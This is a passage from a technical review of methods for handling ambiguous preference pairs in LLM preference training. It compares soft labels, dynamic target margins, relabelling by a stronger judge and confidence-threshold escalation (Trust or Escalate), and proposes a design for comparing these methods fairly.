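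When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy's answers became more extreme. Clamping the labels to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which turned a verdict of 0.99 into a label of 0.6, helped more. The researchers describe these comparisons only in words, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A label of 0.6 can be about right for such a confident verdict. The judge in Landesberg's test was correct 61% of the time when its output probability averaged 0.98.

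*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that the mixed loss is the wrong way to use soft labels in DPO. Its alternative multiplies the implicit margin by $2p-1$:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,h\big)$$

The factor $2p-1$ is the confidence weight $C$ from earlier sections, moved from outside the loss to inside it. The table compares how strongly each method pushes the model toward the label of a pair with $p = 0.6$, with negative numbers indicating a push away from it.

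| Implicit margin $h$ | Ordinary DPO | Mixed loss | Confidence weight outside | $2p-1$ inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The three softer methods are identical at the start of training but differ once the policy has learned to prefer one response. The mixed loss pulls a confident policy back towards 60% confidence, while the other two only give the doubtful label less weight.

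Whether the drag is a fault depends on what the developer wants. The paper's case against it is based on a small simulation with 100 possible actions, where the reward rises steadily across the actions and the training examples cluster in two places. The mixed loss reproduced the pattern of preferences accurately, but the policy's most likely action had a low reward. Ordinary DPO and the new loss both favoured high-reward actions. The new loss also did better in experiments on summaries, dialogue and plans, with labels from a large PaLM 2 model, especially where most labels were only moderately confident. But it used a larger $\beta$ than ordinary DPO, so the loss was not the only difference. A developer who wants to reuse the policy's implicit margins as probabilities has more reason to choose the mixed loss, or one of the tie-aware losses described earlier.

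Soft labels need no extra judging if the judge's probabilities are available. Those probabilities need to be calibrated, and a few hundred correctly labelled pairs are enough to check this.

### Set a different target for each pair

Another group of methods changes how large a margin the policy has to reach. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(h-\gamma)$, where $h$ is the policy's margin and $\gamma$ is the target. With a larger target, the margin has to grow further before the pair's gradient becomes small.

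*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents γ-PO, a method that adapts the target for each pair during training. Pairs with a wide margin under the policy being trained get a higher target, and pairs with a narrow margin get a lower one. A penalty of adjustable strength keeps the targets from drifting too far apart. For example, if the usual target is 1, a near tie with a margin of 0.2 has a weight of 0.69 in the update, and a clear pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.12. Changing their targets to 0.5 and 1.5 respectively changes the weights to 0.57 and 0.18, so the near tie still counts for more, but the difference is smaller.

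Sun and colleagues added this to SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 1.1 points for Llama-3-8B, 1.9 for Mistral-7B, 1.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 5.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Only the Qwen gain is clearly larger than the sampling error of about 1.4 points. The gains on Arena-Hard were larger, between 2.2 and 6.7 points. Adding the method to ordinary DPO gained 1.0 to 2.8 points on AlpacaEval. Training took less than 1% longer, but the strength of the penalty needs tuning.

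γ-PO is meant to protect against wrong labels, but there is little evidence that it does. With Mistral's original labels, it improved SimPO's average score by 2.1 points. When Sun and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels at random, the improvement was 1.4 points, and with 20% it was 1.6. If γ-PO worked mainly by discounting bad labels, the improvement should have grown. Its target also depends on the policy's margin rather than the judge's confidence, so a label with low judge confidence still gets a high target if the policy also favors the chosen response.

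The target margin can come from a labeller instead. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the labeller sees two preference pairs and decides which preference is stronger. The policy's current margin on the weaker pair then becomes the target for the stronger one. People may find this easier than rating the strength of a preference on a scale, because it takes one comparison and no numbers. But it adds a lot of labelling, since the standard recipe uses twice as many of these comparisons as there are preference pairs. In the main experiments, the comparisons came from the rating gaps in UltraFeedback, so they were as consistent as the ratings.

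### Buy a better label

The methods so far use only the judge's first verdict. A developer can instead send ambiguous pairs to a person or a stronger judge, and then has to decide which pairs are worth the money.

Yang and colleagues, whose advice to favour small implicit margins came up earlier, studied this question. A policy's eight answers to each prompt form 28 pairs, from which they picked the one with the smallest implicit margin, the one with the largest, or one at random. They used the reward model PairRM in place of a reliable human to label the chosen pairs, then trained the policy on the result.

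Training on pairs with small margins worked better than training on random pairs, and random pairs worked better than pairs with large margins, whether PairRM or GPT-4 compared the final answers. The same held for selection across prompts. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 improved the policy significantly, while adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made it worse. Over three rounds of training with 5,000 new labels each, the policy trained on the smallest margins improved every time, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined. Labeling more pairs early also helped. Using half the labeling budget in the first round and a sixth in the last gave a win rate of 13.5 according to GPT-4, compared with 12.1 for the reverse.

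Near ties can gain the most from relabelling even though they made poor training data in the experiments, because those experiments tested whether to trust existing labels. Suppose a weak judge is right about 55% of its near ties and 95% of its clear pairs. By the measure behind the confidence weight (the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong), its labels have a value of 0.10 on near ties and 0.90 on clear pairs. If a better judge is right on 85% of the same near ties and 97% of the clear pairs, relabelling raises those values to 0.70 and 0.94, a gain of 0.60 for each near tie and 0.04 for each clear pair.

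Relabelling with a better judge doesn't help if that judge can't separate the answers either, as when careful people split evenly over a pair. In Ryu and colleagues' audit, annotators reached no consensus on most of the pairs that the filter had discarded, so this may be the usual case for some kinds of data. Relabelling helps where the weak judge missed something, such as an error in a proof, but those pairs can't be identified from the judge's margin alone. To check whether relabelling is likely to help, two people could each relabel 100 ambiguous pairs and measure how often they agree.

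Yang and colleagues' setup avoided this problem because PairRM always picks a winner and, since it also evaluated the policies, its labels were correct by definition. They acknowledge that some pairs are harder for people to label, but their count of labels treats all pairs the same. Close pairs are probably among the harder ones. Their margins also measured the student's uncertainty rather than the judge's. If the student is uncertain about a pair but the judge is not, the pair already has a good label and doesn't need relabelling.

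The main drawback of having people relabel ambiguous pairs is the price. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, so having people relabel a tenth of a dataset would cost more than having a language model label all of it. Asking the same judge in a different way is much cheaper. The judge could compare the answers in both orders and average the results. It could also compare the answers directly instead of grading each one, which is how GPT-5 resolved most of its tied grades.

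### Set the threshold from human labels, and escalate the rest

Ambiguous pairs can go to a stronger judge, as a compromise between the weak judge and a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes how to use about 500 human-labelled pairs to decide when to call on the stronger judge.

The developer first chooses a maximum error rate $\alpha$, such as 15%, and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of missing that target, such as 10%. The judge labels the 500 pairs and gives a confidence for each. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, the developer counts the pairs above it, $n$, and the number on which the judge disagrees with people, $k$. The highest error rate that is still plausible is

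$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ labels if each is wrong with probability $R$. If $\hat R^{+}$ is no more than $\alpha$, the developer lowers the threshold and repeats the test, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

For example, suppose 200 pairs have a confidence above 0.9 and the judge gets 20 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 10% and the highest plausible rate is about 13%, so a threshold of 0.9 is acceptable. Above 0.8, there are 300 pairs with 42 errors. The observed rate of 14% would be acceptable, but the highest plausible rate is 17%, so the threshold stays at 0.9. On conversations from Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement, choosing the GPT-4 threshold by the observed rate alone met the target in only 54% of repeated trials. Trusting GPT-4's stated probabilities and setting the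 threshold at 0.85 met it in 0.1%.

Pairs below the threshold can go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and pairs below that threshold can go to an even stronger judge. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that order. On the same conversations, this method met the target in 91% of trials and labeled 63% of the pairs, with GPT-4 supplying less than a fifth of those labels. Without a threshold, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs.

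The other 37% of pairs got no label from any judge, so escalation reduces filtering but doesn't replace it. Those pairs seem to be the contested ones. With a target of 90%, people agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on the pairs without a label and 90.2% on the others. The difference in length between answers was almost the same in both groups, which is mildly reassuring about length bias, but it doesn't show whether the longer answer won more often among the remaining labels.

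To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples labelled by a different person, and average the probabilities. This helps weak judges most. On AlpacaEval, it cut Mistral-7B's calibration error from 37% to 8% and raised its accuracy from 62% to 68%. It also requires more runs, and the full procedure cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every pair. With a single prompt per judge, the cost fell to 0.66 of that, and coverage dropped only from 63% to 61%.

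Results on other data are less encouraging. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with newer open judges. On HH-RLHF, which most of the weak-judge experiments in earlier sections used, it reached the target of 85% human agreement in only 37 to 47% of trials, instead of the expected 90% or so. They attribute this to the judges' confidence, which didn't always rise with human agreement. That may not fully explain the failures, because the test should stop early when it reaches a bad threshold, whatever the order of the pairs. Noise in the pairs used to check the result could also contribute, and 85% is an ambitious target when the human labels are so noisy.

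One remedy is to train a small network to predict agreement from the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples. This raised the success rate on HH-RLHF to between 43 and 52%, which is still poor. With five examples from each of five annotators, the method runs the judge on all 155 possible sets for every pair. It also needs about 3,000 additional training examples for each dataset. Given these requirements, a developer might prefer to buy more human labels.

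Both studies tested the labels but did not train a policy on them. A guaranteed error rate of 15% is an average over all the labels that pass, so the errors could still follow a pattern that a student model can learn.

### Comparing the options fairly

Most of these methods have only been compared with ordinary DPO. To choose between them, a developer could fix one set of pairs, one judge and one definition of "ambiguous", and then train these policies from the same checkpoint:

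| Run | Ambiguous pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Judge's hard label | Judge's hard label |
| Drop | Removed | Judge's hard label |
| Random drop | Judge's hard label, except those removed by chance | The same total number removed at random from the whole dataset |
| Imitate | Supervised training on the chosen answer | Judge's hard label |
| Soft label | Calibrated probability | Calibrated probability |
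| Relabel | New label from a better judge | Judge's hard label |
| Random relabel | Relabelled only by chance | The same total number relabelled at random from the whole dataset |

The random runs separate the effect of choosing ambiguous pairs from the effect of dropping or relabelling any pairs. If dropping ambiguous pairs does no better than dropping random ones, the benefit comes from having less data. If relabelling ambiguous pairs does no better than relabelling random ones, the money spent improves label accuracy in general, and the judge's margins aren't helping to choose which pairs to relabel. The random selections should have the same mix of prompts as the ambiguous pairs.

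Every run should also get the same number of updates. With 50,000 pairs, of which 10,000 are ambiguous, and 100 pairs per update, one pass takes 500 updates with all the data and 400 after dropping the ambiguous pairs. The run on the smaller dataset should continue into a second pass until it reaches 500. Because repetition can cause overfitting, comparing checkpoints saved at 400 updates is also worthwhile. Even with equal updates, the amount of training can differ, because a soft label of 0.6 initially produces a gradient only a fifth as large as a hard label's. Each run therefore needs its own learning rate and $\beta$, chosen from the same number of trials on separate validation data.

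The test set needs close pairs that are set aside before any filtering and labelled by several people. Selecting them by the judge's margin would favour pairs the judge scores as nearly equal, so it is better to draw pairs at random and treat those on which annotators disagree as close. With 400 such pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 points, so detecting a difference of a point or two would take several thousand.

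Methods for handling ambiguous pairs should be tested on clear pairs as well as close ones. Chittepu and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for pairs below and above each rating gap, and found that one version of their method improved on weak preferences but got worse on strong ones. That version had the best overall accuracy, about 8 points ahead of the nearest baseline, but another version with lower accuracy produced better answers. A comparison should therefore report each method's accuracy on close and clear pairs, people's judgments of the policies' answers, and the cost of labelling and training. Accuracy and judgments should be averaged over several training runs.
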